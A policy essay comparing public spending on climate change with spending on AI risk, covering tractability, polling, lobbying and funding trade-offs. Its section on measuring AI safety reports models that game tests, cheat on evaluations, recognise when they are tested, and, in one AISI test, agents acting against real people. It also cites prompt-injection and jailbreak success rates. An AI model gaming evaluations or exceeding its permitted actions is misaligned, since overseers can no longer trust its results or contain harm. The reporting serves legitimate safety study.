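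A 2022 US law required the government to assess global catastrophic risks. The research organisation RAND did the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in 2024, covering AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes. RAND expected the danger from AI to grow over the following decade. RAND treated both AI and climate change as serious risks, but the Trump administration's statements have given them less weight. The intelligence agencies' 2025 survey of threats left out climate change, and in September 2025 Trump told the UN that climate change was a "con job". Vice President JD Vance opened a speech on AI in Paris in February 2025 by saying that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

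Low perceived severity therefore fits American policy better than European policy. Within the United States, it fits the climate cuts better than it fits AI policy. Trump objected to slowing AI development because of China, and a president could believe that AI is very dangerous and still fear a Chinese lead more.

The World Economic Forum asks more than 1,000 experts and leaders each year to rank global risks. In the 2026 report, they ranked extreme weather first and harm from AI fifth over the next ten years, but ranked AI 30th over the next two. This partly supports the severity explanation, because budgets cover the next few years and the respondents expect most AI harm later. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one risk is than another, so the difference between first and fifth can't by itself justify spending hundreds or thousands of times as much on climate change.

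Certainty generally seems to explain more than severity does. British departments have a standard value for each tonne of carbon dioxide, so an official who wants money for heat pumps can show the Treasury what the avoided emissions are worth. An official who wants another £20 million for AI testing has no agreed estimate of how much the testing would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and no agreed value for a small reduction.

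## How far money and policy can reduce each risk

Nobody can say how much a given sum of money would reduce AI risk. This uncertainty could justify spending less on it, but only if the money would in fact achieve little.

A risk is tractable when people know what works, organisations can use more money well, and governments can make those who cause the harm comply. The technical, financial and political sides of a problem can differ in difficulty. For example, doctors know how to prevent measles and the vaccine is cheap, but outbreaks continue where parents refuse it.

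### What works against climate change

The tonne of carbon dioxide gives climate policy a common unit. If a £7,500 grant for a heat pump prevents 30 tonnes of emissions over the pump's life, it costs £250 a tonne, and a finance ministry can compare that with a wind farm that prevents emissions for £50 a tonne. The unit also covers other gases, since a tonne of methane warms the planet about as much over a century as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It can't be used to compare adaptation projects such as flood walls and heat warning systems, which prevent different kinds of harm and don't cut emissions.

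Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by 90% and the cost of large batteries by 93%, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'*. The cost of battery storage fell from $2,634 to $197 per kilowatt-hour. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) estimate in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* that renewable power prevented 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. The world still emitted about 38 billion tonnes from fossil fuels that year, and the 8.4 billion seems to include emissions prevented by decades-old hydroelectric dams.

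Governments helped cause these cost falls. In 2000, Germany promised owners of new solar panels a fixed price of about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price. Households and farmers then bought panels that would otherwise have lost them money. Manufacturers built bigger factories to meet the demand and learned to make panels with less silicon and less waste. Lower prices attracted buyers in countries with smaller subsidies, and eventually buyers who received no subsidy.

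Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT studied why solar panels became cheaper between 1980 and 2012. They found that public and private research mattered most over the whole period, and that larger factories mattered almost as much after 2001. Policies that created demand encouraged much of the private research and factory building.

As a rule of thumb, panel prices fall by about 20% each time the world's total solar capacity doubles. Capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 1,860 in 2024, or roughly five and a half doublings, which would cut prices by about 70%. The cost of solar electricity fell further, partly because panel prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. Dardour and colleagues attribute that drop mainly to a huge expansion of Chinese factories, which left manufacturers with thin profits.

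Climate change is tractable today partly because governments paid to make it so. In 1990, solar power was a very expensive way to cut emissions, but anyone could measure how much electricity a panel produced, so buyers knew the technology worked.

Progress is much slower in cement, steel, aviation, shipping and farming. About 60% of a cement plant's emissions come from the limestone, which releases carbon dioxide when heated, so clean electricity can't remove them. Steelmakers can use hydrogen instead of coal, but clean hydrogen is expensive. Low-carbon fuel made up less than 1% of jet fuel in 2025. Cattle and rice fields give off methane, and few governments have tried to make farmers reduce it. Abraham and colleagues find the largest funding shortfalls in industry and farming.

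More public money could still do a lot of good, though perhaps not by financing solar farms that banks would fund anyway. In many poorer countries, the main obstacle is now the cost of borrowing. A new solar farm costs about $667 per kilowatt and runs at about 16% of its full capacity on average. If the owner pays 5% a year for capital over 25 years, they have to earn about $34 per megawatt-hour to cover the building cost. At 12%, they have to earn about $61 from the same farm. A public lender that takes on some of the risk can therefore make a large difference where private lenders charge high rates.

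In richer countries, the obstacle is more often getting permission to build. Dardour and colleagues put the cost of solar electricity at $36 per megawatt-hour in China, $62 in the United States and $65 in Germany. The difference is partly due to slow permits and grid connection delays, which a larger subsidy would not fix.

### Why AI safety is hard to measure

AI risk has no common unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide. The security company Gray Swan compares models on 17 separate criteria. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, 2.3% of attacks succeeded against another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% against one of Nvidia's models. These measurements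 are useful, but nobody knows how much less a model would have to cheat to make up for a given weakness to attack, or how either relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

It is also easier to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. If a tester runs a model 3,000 times without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Showing that it fails less than once in a million runs would take about 3 million runs without a failure. At a rate of one failure in a million, a model that handled a billion requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day.

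This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons.

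A failed attempt can also mislead testers, because the model may have been given too little computing power. The AI Security Institute found that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power. In July 2026, the institute reported that models cheated in every one of its tests of cyber abilities.

It is easier to show that a model is dangerous, but the results still need interpretation. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. The better of the two typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models an easier start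 than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reconsider their risk assessments, but warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Methods that work now may also fail on stronger models, as AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* acknowledges. A wind turbine keeps working when someone builds a larger coal plant, but a safeguard that works on a model that can't deceive its testers may be useless against one that can. AI safety spending may therefore have to keep rising just to hold the risk steady.

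### What public bodies have achieved

In November 2024, the British and American institutes published results from their pre-release testing of an upgraded Anthropic model. A month later they published results from a joint pre-release test of an OpenAI model. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to CAISI.

These figures count tests, not reductions in risk. A test reduces risk only if it reveals a weakness that the company then fixes, or if it leads someone to delay a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger budget and staff may explain the difference, but CAISI may also have reported weaknesses that the companies didn't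 publish.

Safeguards have improved, at least for a time. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed roughly 40 times as long to find a general way around a model's safety rules as they had for the previous generation. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Two months later, AISI published an automated attack that could defeat even the best-defended systems. Finding this attack before criminals did is an achievement, but it also suggests that the 40-fold gain was fragile.

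Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. It paused its most dangerous tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute lost weeks of testing while companies continued to develop new models.

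So far, public bodies working on AI risk have mostly found problems, with some evidence that these were fixed. None has shown how much its work has lowered the chance of a disaster. The work may still have reduced the risk, since a catastrophe that testers helped to prevent would not appear in the statistics.

### How much more money the field could use

The Alignment Project, a British-led grant programme, provides rare data on how many researchers want funding. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. It awarded £27 million to 60 of those, an average of about £450,000 each. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more, and funding all of the roughly 740 rejected applications would have cost about £333 million.

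The lower figure is probably closer to what the programme could have spent well, since the reviewers had already judged the other applications on relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team. But some of the applications they dropped early may have been good, because reviewers who can fund only 60 projects have little reason to shortlist 300. In February, AISI said a second round would open in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

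IFP estimated the cost of each task the administration has given the American testing centre. A limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million, at about $350,000 per technical employee including overheads. The larger budget would pay for about 185 people, as well as computing, contracts and other costs. IFP wants the centre to grow, and its estimate does not cover how much risk the tasks would remove. IFP says many more staff could be useful in one area, hidden backdoors and deliberate attacks on models, because the research problems there are still open.

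It is harder to find people to work on AI safety than to find work for them to do. Government pay is a particular problem, because senior researchers would need more than the normal federal maximum, IFP expects. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety worldwide, including 600 technical researchers, up from about 300 in 2022. At $350,000 each, the workforce would cost $385 million a year. If better funding allowed it to double every two years, it would reach about 35,000 people after a decade and cost about $12 billion a year.

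The field may be able to grow faster than this, because it can recruit from other subjects. The Alignment Project's grants went to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, among others. Money can also buy computing power to run AI agents as researchers, which would ease the shortage of people. But people would still have to check the agents' work, and the AI Security Institute is testing whether models would sabotage safety research.

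### The risk of spending too much too fast

Some supporters of AI safety want far larger sums. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), uses Jones's model to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times the world's 2024 total of just over $100 million. Jones's model depends on an assumption about how effective the money would be, which is especially doubtful for a sum this large.

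If a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year on AI risk, it would have about $91 million for each person who now works in the field. Only AI companies could use that much money quickly. They might spend it on research that improves safety but also makes their models more capable, as happened when training on human feedback turned language models into popular chatbots. People in the field also disagree about which projects help, and some believe others' work has made the danger worse. A government that can't tell who is right could fund the race it wants to slow, so spending $100 billion might well be worse than spending nothing.

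This argument is strong against spending $100 billion next year but weak against raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million. A government can increase funding in stages and stop if the results are poor. It can also start with work that is unlikely to speed up AI, such as fixing software vulnerabilities or watching for new diseases. Climate policy has also caused harm. European support for biofuels encouraged some farmers to clear forest for palm oil, and the EU responded by restricting the worst fuels while continuing to spend on climate.

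Mistakes with AI may be harder to reverse, however. A government can stop subsidising a harmful fuel, but it can't make researchers forget a method that makes models more powerful.

### A few companies or billions of emitters

Climate policy has to change what billions of people drive, eat and use to heat their homes, while frontier AI comes from a handful of companies. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the American centre test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

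The companies also depend on a few firms for their chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply, or require chip buyers to follow safety rules. Nobody has comparable control over coal, because dozens of countries can mine their own.

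The American government has shown that it can block individual models. In 2026 it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But Transformer reports that the decision on the Anthropic models came out of a struggle among people close to the president, and that the testing centre's findings seem to have had little influence. The government still needs a sound way to decide which models to block.

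An industry can be hard to restrict even when its production is fairly concentrated, as it is in fossil fuels. The Carbon Majors database, which traces emissions back to fuel and cement producers, links about half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2023 to 36 companies. Governments still find it hard to restrict those companies because billions of customers want what they sell. As more people and businesses come to depend on AI companies, those companies may become just as hard to restrict.

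Second Thoughts points to another weakness in the case for government effort on AI risk. Clean energy can now be cheaper than fossil fuels, so even a company that cares nothing about the climate may build a solar farm. Safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI in the same way. Some safety work is profitable, because customers don't want a model that deletes their files. But a company earns little by reducing a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, so governments would probably have to enforce safety rules indefinitely.

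### Speed and the rivalry with China

The small number of companies helps regulators only while those companies are well ahead. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Once a developer publishes such a model, a government can't recall it and would have to regulate anyone with enough computing power instead of a few companies.

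Safeguards built into an open model may not last either. In October, the institute tested protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving it out worked well at first, but further training might restore the missing abilities.

The two open models in the July comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, came from Chinese companies. If American companies paused for six months and Chinese ones didn't, the pause could erase most or all of the American lead in cyber abilities. The comparison is rough, since Chinese companies may have better unpublished models. Still, the comparison makes President Trump's objection to a slower pace hard to dismiss, and it shows why a national rule can seem less attractive than an agreement between the two countries.

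In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio is optimistic about such an agreement because, he argues, each country has an interest in making the other follow some rules, as happened with nuclear weapons. But each side would need ways to check that the other kept to it. Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily because it uses so much electricity, but finding out what its owners are training there is harder. By contrast, countries can check each other's reported carbon emissions against fuel sales and satellite measurements.

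How much a government can do about AI risk also varies between countries. Britain has no frontier AI company of its own, so AISI depends on foreign companies for access to their models. In September 2026, there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. AISI confirmed that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Doubling AISI's budget would not have restored its access. In October, Britain's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

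### How much of the gap tractability explains

Part of the gap would exist even if both problems were equally tractable, because their remedies cost different amounts. Replacing the world's power stations, vehicles and boilers costs trillions of dollars, although people would otherwise have spent much of that money on fossil fuels. Second Thoughts predicts that the direct cost of AI safety measures will be trivial by comparison.

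Much of the remaining gap in spending reflects limits on how much money the field can absorb, at least for now. Fully equipping the American centre would cost $74 million more than it gets today. Funding the shortlisted Alignment Project proposals that were rejected would add about $25 million, and funding every rejected application would add about $450 million. If governments spent these amounts every year, the high total for AI risk would rise from $420 million to between $520 million and $940 million. Public climate finance would still be about 800 to 1,500 times as large, compared with 1,800 times today. Other countries could surely find good projects too, but probably not hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

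These limits can't explain why governments spend less than the field could use now. Congress gives CAISI $10 million, although even a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million. Uncertainty about what more money would achieve is probably part of the reason; Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody knew how much the centre needed. But Congress could find out at little cost, for instance by doubling the budget and checking what the centre achieved.

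Tractability also becomes a weaker explanation over time. If the workforce grew to 35,000 in a decade and governments paid for all of it, today's public climate finance would be only about 60 times as large as spending on AI risk. The history of solar power shows that a field can't grow that fast without early funding, so a government that waits for AI safety to become tractable before funding it may delay that progress.

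Tractability also does not explain the shortage of binding rules. A law requiring tests before release would cost the state relatively little and apply to only a few companies. If governments simply chose the most tractable policies, they would probably have passed such laws before spending much on research, but this testing is still voluntary in both Britain and the United States.

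## Public concern and political incentives

Governments may leave cheap and workable policies unused because few voters ask for them. Pollsters measure both worry and salience. Worry is how dangerous people consider something when a pollster brings it up, while salience is how much it matters to them compared with everything else they have to think about when they vote. People can therefore consider a risk serious and still give priority to more immediate problems.

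In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in autumn 2026, 62% of Americans said AI could threaten humankind's future. In a poll by David Shor, a pollster who works mostly for Democrats, 64% of voters said AI was very or somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival. But AI came 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's ranking of what matters to voters, according to the newsletter thezvi.

Fewer people express worry about AI when poll questions use firmer wording than "could," because almost anything could happen. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. In the same poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 73% saw a high risk that it would break into secure computer systems.

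### How American voters rank the two issues

Survey results on how important an issue is also depend heavily on how many issues people may choose. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in October how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the midterm elections. The "very important" percentages for all 16 add up to 823, so the average voter gave that answer about eight times. A voter can give an issue that rating even if it has no effect on how they vote.

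Other pollsters asked respondents to be more selective. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Gallup telephoned 1,057 registered voters and asked what was "extremely important", according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), voters in competitive House districts apparently had to pick a single issue. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words.

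| Poll, 2026 | Question | AI | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, October | "Very important" to vote | 44% | 41% (environment and climate policy) |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Among the most important issues for vote | 35% | – |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | "Extremely important" to vote | 30% (data-centre construction only) | 29% |
| Navigator, May | One main issue | 1% | 2% (climate and environment) |
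| Economist/YouGov, 10–12 October | Most important problem, in own words | No separate category | 1% (environment) |

Climate change and AI come within a few points of each other in every poll that covers both, and both are far behind the economy, which 84% of voters in Pew's poll called very important. Climate change came last of the 11 issues in Gallup's poll. In the Economist/YouGov poll, only 2% of answers were counted as "other", so hardly anyone can have named AI unprompted unless the pollsters counted those answers under another problem.

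Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, that prices concern the public so much more than the national debt because "we all feel them", while debt is more abstract. A rise in average temperature and the chance of losing control of an AI model probably seem abstract too. A data centre is much easier to picture, and 72% of adults in a September Quinnipiac poll opposed building one in their community.

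Concern about climate change is concentrated among Democratic voters, while concern about AI is spread more evenly across the parties. In Pew's survey, 66% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called environment and climate policy very important, compared with 15% of those who backed Republicans. For AI the figures were 54% and 34%.

These answers measure interest in AI generally, so some of the 44% must have been thinking about jobs, electricity bills or their children's schoolwork rather than catastrophic risk. But about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC in September that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

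### Other countries

Climate change ranks higher as a public concern outside the United States. For the French insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 24,000 people in 19 countries. They ranked climate change first and AI second, up from seventh a year earlier. The 4,345 experts also surveyed ranked AI first, but 89% of them came from AXA, according to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026). AXA also changed its panel and its list of risks in 2026, which may explain part of AI's rise.

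The ranking of risks varies a lot between countries. Italians put climate change first and AI ninth, according to Il Giornale's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), and Spaniards put AI eighth, according to El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026). Ipsos finished its interviews on 24 June, a few weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so AI might rank higher now. Western Europe was having heatwaves at the time of the interviews, which may have pushed climate change up the ranking.

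AXA's ranking measures worry more than salience, because Ipsos asked people to choose five risks from a list of 20 by their possible impact on society. Inflation and healthcare did not compete for their attention as they do in an election. People who chose AI most often cited human rights, bias and misuse of data, followed by jobs, according to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026), so their worries were mostly not about extinction.

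MSC and Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 11,099 people in 11 countries. Environmental risks ranked highest across Brazil, India, China and South Africa, while cyberattacks, economic crisis and disinformation ranked highest in the G7 countries. Between 2021 and 2025, climate change fell five places in the G7 ranking, and AI and autonomous robots rose 12. The share of people who considered climate change an imminent risk also fell, although climate finance grew in those years.

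### Whether salience explains the gap

If governments divided money according to Pew's percentages, AI would get slightly more than the climate. Even if only one in ten of the voters who called AI very important had catastrophic risk in mind, that would be 4.4% of voters, against 41% for the environment and climate, a ratio of about one to nine. Public climate finance is at least 1,800 times as large as public spending on AI risk, so the current concerns of American voters can't explain a gap that large.

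Government spending isn't proportional to the public concern measured in polls. Perhaps only the top two or three issues affect budgets, and the rest get what is left. In that case, public concern would bring little money to either climate change or AI, and the hundreds of billions spent on the climate would need another explanation.

Public concern could explain more of the difference in Italy or Spain, where people are much more concerned about climate change than about AI. It explains very little in China, where the government doesn't face competitive elections. China's state-owned firms and financial institutions supply nearly a third of public climate finance.

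Politicians may also act on what they think voters want, which polls of voters don't measure. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April 2026. Only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three most important issues for voters, while 14% expected energy to be. If members of Congress thought the same, they had little electoral reason to seek a larger testing centre that spring. This could help to explain why CAISI still had $10 million, but it doesn't explain much of the total public spending on climate change.

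The explanation would also be weakened if salience changed without a matching change in spending, as happened with climate change. In September 2024, 21% of registered voters called climate change extremely important (Gallup, 2024), compared with 29% in October 2026. Between the two polls, Congress cut many of the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. Part of the rise may not be real, because the polls covered different kinds of election, but concern certainly did not collapse in line with the cuts.

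### Whether budgets follow concern years later

A defender of the salience explanation can reply that budgets take years to catch up with public concern. Voters have to elect sympathetic politicians, who have to pass laws, and then agencies must hire people and sign contracts. On this view, today's climate spending reflects what people cared about a decade ago, and AI budgets are small because voters only recently began to care about AI risk.

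Shor reported in September 2026 that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. No US federal budget reflects that increase yet, because Congress hasn't settled the one for 2027.

Climate spending fits less well, because the Inflation Reduction Act passed without any large rise in concern among voters as a whole. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, 35% of registered voters called global warming very important to their vote in autumn 2025, only three points more than in 2014, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*. *‘Policy problem from hell’ takes a back seat in midterm elections* (Sternberg, 2022) reports that global warming ranked 24th of 29 issues in a Yale survey in April 2022, four months before the law passed. Gallup found in autumn 2022 that the issue's importance to voters was about average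 for a midterm year.

Between 2014 and 2025, the share calling global warming very important rose by 12 points among liberal Democrats and by nine points among moderate and conservative Democrats, while it fell slightly among Republicans. No Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. So a delayed response to public concern is still plausible if policy follows concern within the governing party rather than the national average.

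AI might do fairly well by that standard. More than half of Democratic supporters already call it very important, and Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, though Trump can still veto their bills. If AI stays about as important to voters until 2030 and CAISSI still gets around $10 million, a lag between public concern and spending will look like a weak explanation for the low budget. If the budget instead grew tenfold after voters had lost interest, that would suggest that something other than public concern was driving it.

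Britain may already be a counterexample to a long lag between public attention and government spending. The Treasury announced its extra money for AISI within weeks of the surge in public attention. But officials had probably been discussing the money for longer than that, and a government can expand an existing institute faster than it can create a new one.

### The age of the issue

Governments may spend less on AI risk than on climate change because AI governance is newer, which is a different explanation from a lag behind public concern. Even if voters had cared about climate change from the start, governments would have needed time to build agencies, train specialists and find projects worth funding. AI governance is about as old now as climate governance was in 1991, so the fair comparison may be with climate budgets from that year.

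The United States already had a large climate research program. The Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal research on climate and other environmental changes, had a budget of about $660 million in 1990 and about $950 million in 1991, the latter worth well over $2 billion in today's money. CAISI and the rest of NIST's AI work together have about $55 million a year, so the United States was spending roughly 40 times as much on climate research at the same stage.

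That ratio is too high as a measure of priorities. Much of the 1991 money paid for NASA satellites, which are expensive and which the government also wanted for other reasons. The programme also covered subjects such as the ozone layer. If only a tenth of the money was comparable to AI safety work, that tenth would still be about four times the present AI figure.

Age seems to explain much of the gap, which is closer to tens to one than thousands to one when climate change and AI risk are compared at the same age. It doesn't explain why AI risk is behind where climate change was at that age, or why CAISI's budget has stayed flat when spending on American climate research grew by about 45% in a single year at the same stage.

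Governments can also fund a new problem quickly when they want to. In May 2020, when Covid-19 was a few months old, the US government announced almost $10 billion for Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme. In July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, so frontier AI was evidently not too new for the government to fund.

If AI budgets are small mainly because the institutions are young, they should climb steeply over the next decade. For AI, the equivalent of 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, is 2032. If public bodies still have budgets in the tens of millions by then, that would be strong evidence that something besides their youth is holding them back.

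### Who gains from climate spending

Suppose a government subsidises a battery factory. The owner makes money, the town gets jobs, and the local legislator gets publicity from opening it. All of them will object if a later government cancels the subsidy, whether or not they care about the climate. The taxpayers who fund it each lose too little to organise against it. An AI testing centre has no comparable group to defend it, because people don't know whether they are among those it may save from a disaster.

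Climate spending can also appeal to voters who don't care much about the climate, because a project such as a wind farm can be described as either energy policy or climate policy. Pew found that 54% of voters called energy policy very important, compared with 41% for environment and climate policy. Among supporters of Republican candidates, the figures were 48% and 15%.

Energy security can be a strong motive for spending that looks like climate policy in the accounts. Within three months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Commission proposed a plan worth about €300 billion, mostly in loans, to end the EU's dependence on Russian fuel. Much of it was for renewable power and saving energy, but the Commission acted quickly because the EU relied on Russian gas.

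How governments spend climate finance also suggests that limiting the damage from warming is not their main aim. Most mitigation money buys something saleable or useful, while adaptation gets very little. If limiting damage were the main aim, governments would probably spend more on sea defences and less on solar farms that private investors would build anyway.

This explanation also has a problem, because the people who benefit from spending can't always protect it. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leadership not to repeal all the clean energy tax credits, since companies in their districts had already started building. Congress still cut the credits for wind, solar and electric cars in 2025. It kept longer-lasting support for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries, which are easier to defend as a reliable energy supply. Arguments about energy security seem to have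 protected climate spending better than arguments about local jobs.

About a quarter of public climate finance goes to other countries, and the donor's voters gain little from it beyond some export orders. This part of the spending is hard to explain by domestic beneficiaries, although it is the part that has been shrinking.

AI risk may soon offer a better test of whether public spending is held back by a lack of groups that benefit from it. Cybersecurity and biosecurity, which account for about two-thirds of Britain's October package, already have companies, laboratories and government departments that want contracts. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord could also become an industry with an interest in more testing. If that industry grows large and public budgets for AI risk still don't increase, the lack of beneficiaries was probably never the main obstacle.

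### Lobbying and the wish for faster AI

Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, ten times CAISSI's annual budget. It opposes candidates who support regulation it considers excessive. The policy analyst Leicht writes in *The Flood* that high-profile industry spending has led some candidates to avoid commenting on AI. Candidates who avoid the subject also make no campaign promises to fund government work on it.

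Some political money supports AI safety. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Leicht expects many newly rich employees of AI companies to fund safety campaigns. Safety advocates can also obstruct public spending on safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan over the Great American AI Act, which would have raised the testing centre's funding but overridden many state laws. Leicht doubts that the bill would have passed anyway.

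Lobbying explains weak rules better than it explains small budgets. A law that lets a regulator block a release could cost an AI company billions, while a larger CAISI would cost it almost nothing, and OpenAI has lobbied to preserve the centre's power. Similarly, the oil industry spent decades resisting carbon taxes and emissions limits, but governments still provided hundreds of billions for clean energy, perhaps because a subsidy for solar panels threatens an oil company less than a tax on its product.

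If pressure from AI companies were the main reason for low spending, countries without a frontier company should spend more than countries with one. Britain does, but Canada and Singapore have each promised even less than CAISSI gets, and nobody has shown that lobbyists stopped them from promising more.

Governments may hold back on addressing AI risk even without lobbying, because many of them want AI to advance quickly. They expect it to bring economic growth and military advantage, and they fear that another country will gain these first. This explanation fits the American budget better than any of the others. The administration wants far more money for AI infrastructure than for testing, and even the testing centre has to protect American companies from foreign regulation. The explanation also fits the gap between policy and public opinion, since 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was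 developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly.

A government can want faster AI and still fund safety. Britain's October package included about three times as much money for AI security as for supporting British AI companies. Ministers seem to think people will use AI more if they trust it. If other governments that are keen on AI did the same, ambition would no longer be a good explanation for small safety budgets. The United States could be an early example, because the president's 2027 budget request would more than double CAISI's funding while the administration continues to promote rapid development.

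## Whether more effort on AI risk would mean less on climate change

Few people who call AI risk neglected want governments to take money from climate policy, but comparing the two budgets invites the idea. An argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. AI risk is at least as severe as climate change.
2. Extra effort would reduce AI risk.
3. AI risk is far more neglected, so the next dollar does more good there.
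4. The two problems compete for the same money and attention.

If all four hold, governments should move some effort from climate change to AI risk.

Nobody can check the probabilities that determine whether AI risk is at least as severe as climate change, though on most expert estimates its expected death toll is at least comparable. Extra effort on AI risk would probably help if governments raised budgets in stages, but could do harm if they spent $100 billion at once. AI risk is clearly neglected, but concluding that an extra dollar would do more good there than on climate change requires further assumptions about how returns fall as budgets grow.

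Even if the first three premises are true, they only support spending more on AI risk. Someone could accept them and want the money to come from roads, defence or higher taxes. Taking it from climate policy makes sense only if work on AI risk and climate policy compete with each other.

### Where the money could come from

The $100 million a year proposed for CAISSI is about 0.013% of the climate finance that governments and public banks provide each year. It is 0.07% of the $140 billion that comes from governments' own budgets, so even a tenfold increase for CAISSI would not require cutting climate spending.

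Most climate money couldn't be moved to work on AI risk, because public lenders expect it back and an AI testing centre couldn't repay a loan, since it sells nothing.

The money saved by recent cuts to climate spending has not gone to AI risk either. When Congress cut clean energy tax credits in 2025, the savings helped to pay for other tax cuts, and the American testing centre's funding stayed at $10 million. Britain's October 2026 Budget cut home insulation grants and funded AI security, but the £1 billion from the grants was meant for defence. The president's 2027 request for NIST would give the American centre another $17 million while cutting the agency's laboratory programmes by $115 million, so the centre may compete most directly for money with other scientists at NIST.

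Spending on AI risk would compete more seriously with spending on climate change as the sums grow. The corrected version of Jones's rough calculation implies spending more than $50 billion a year in the United States alone, over a third of what all the world's governments spend on the climate from their own budgets. A research funder with a fixed budget faces this trade-off at any scale, because an extra £50 million for AI safety has to come from another subject.

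If climate spending had to shrink, it would matter a lot which part was cut. In the Times Leader, Mukunda cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar spent on flood protection prevents $3 to $4 of flood damage over 30 years. Cutting flood protection would be expensive, while withdrawing public loans that private banks would replace might cost almost nothing.

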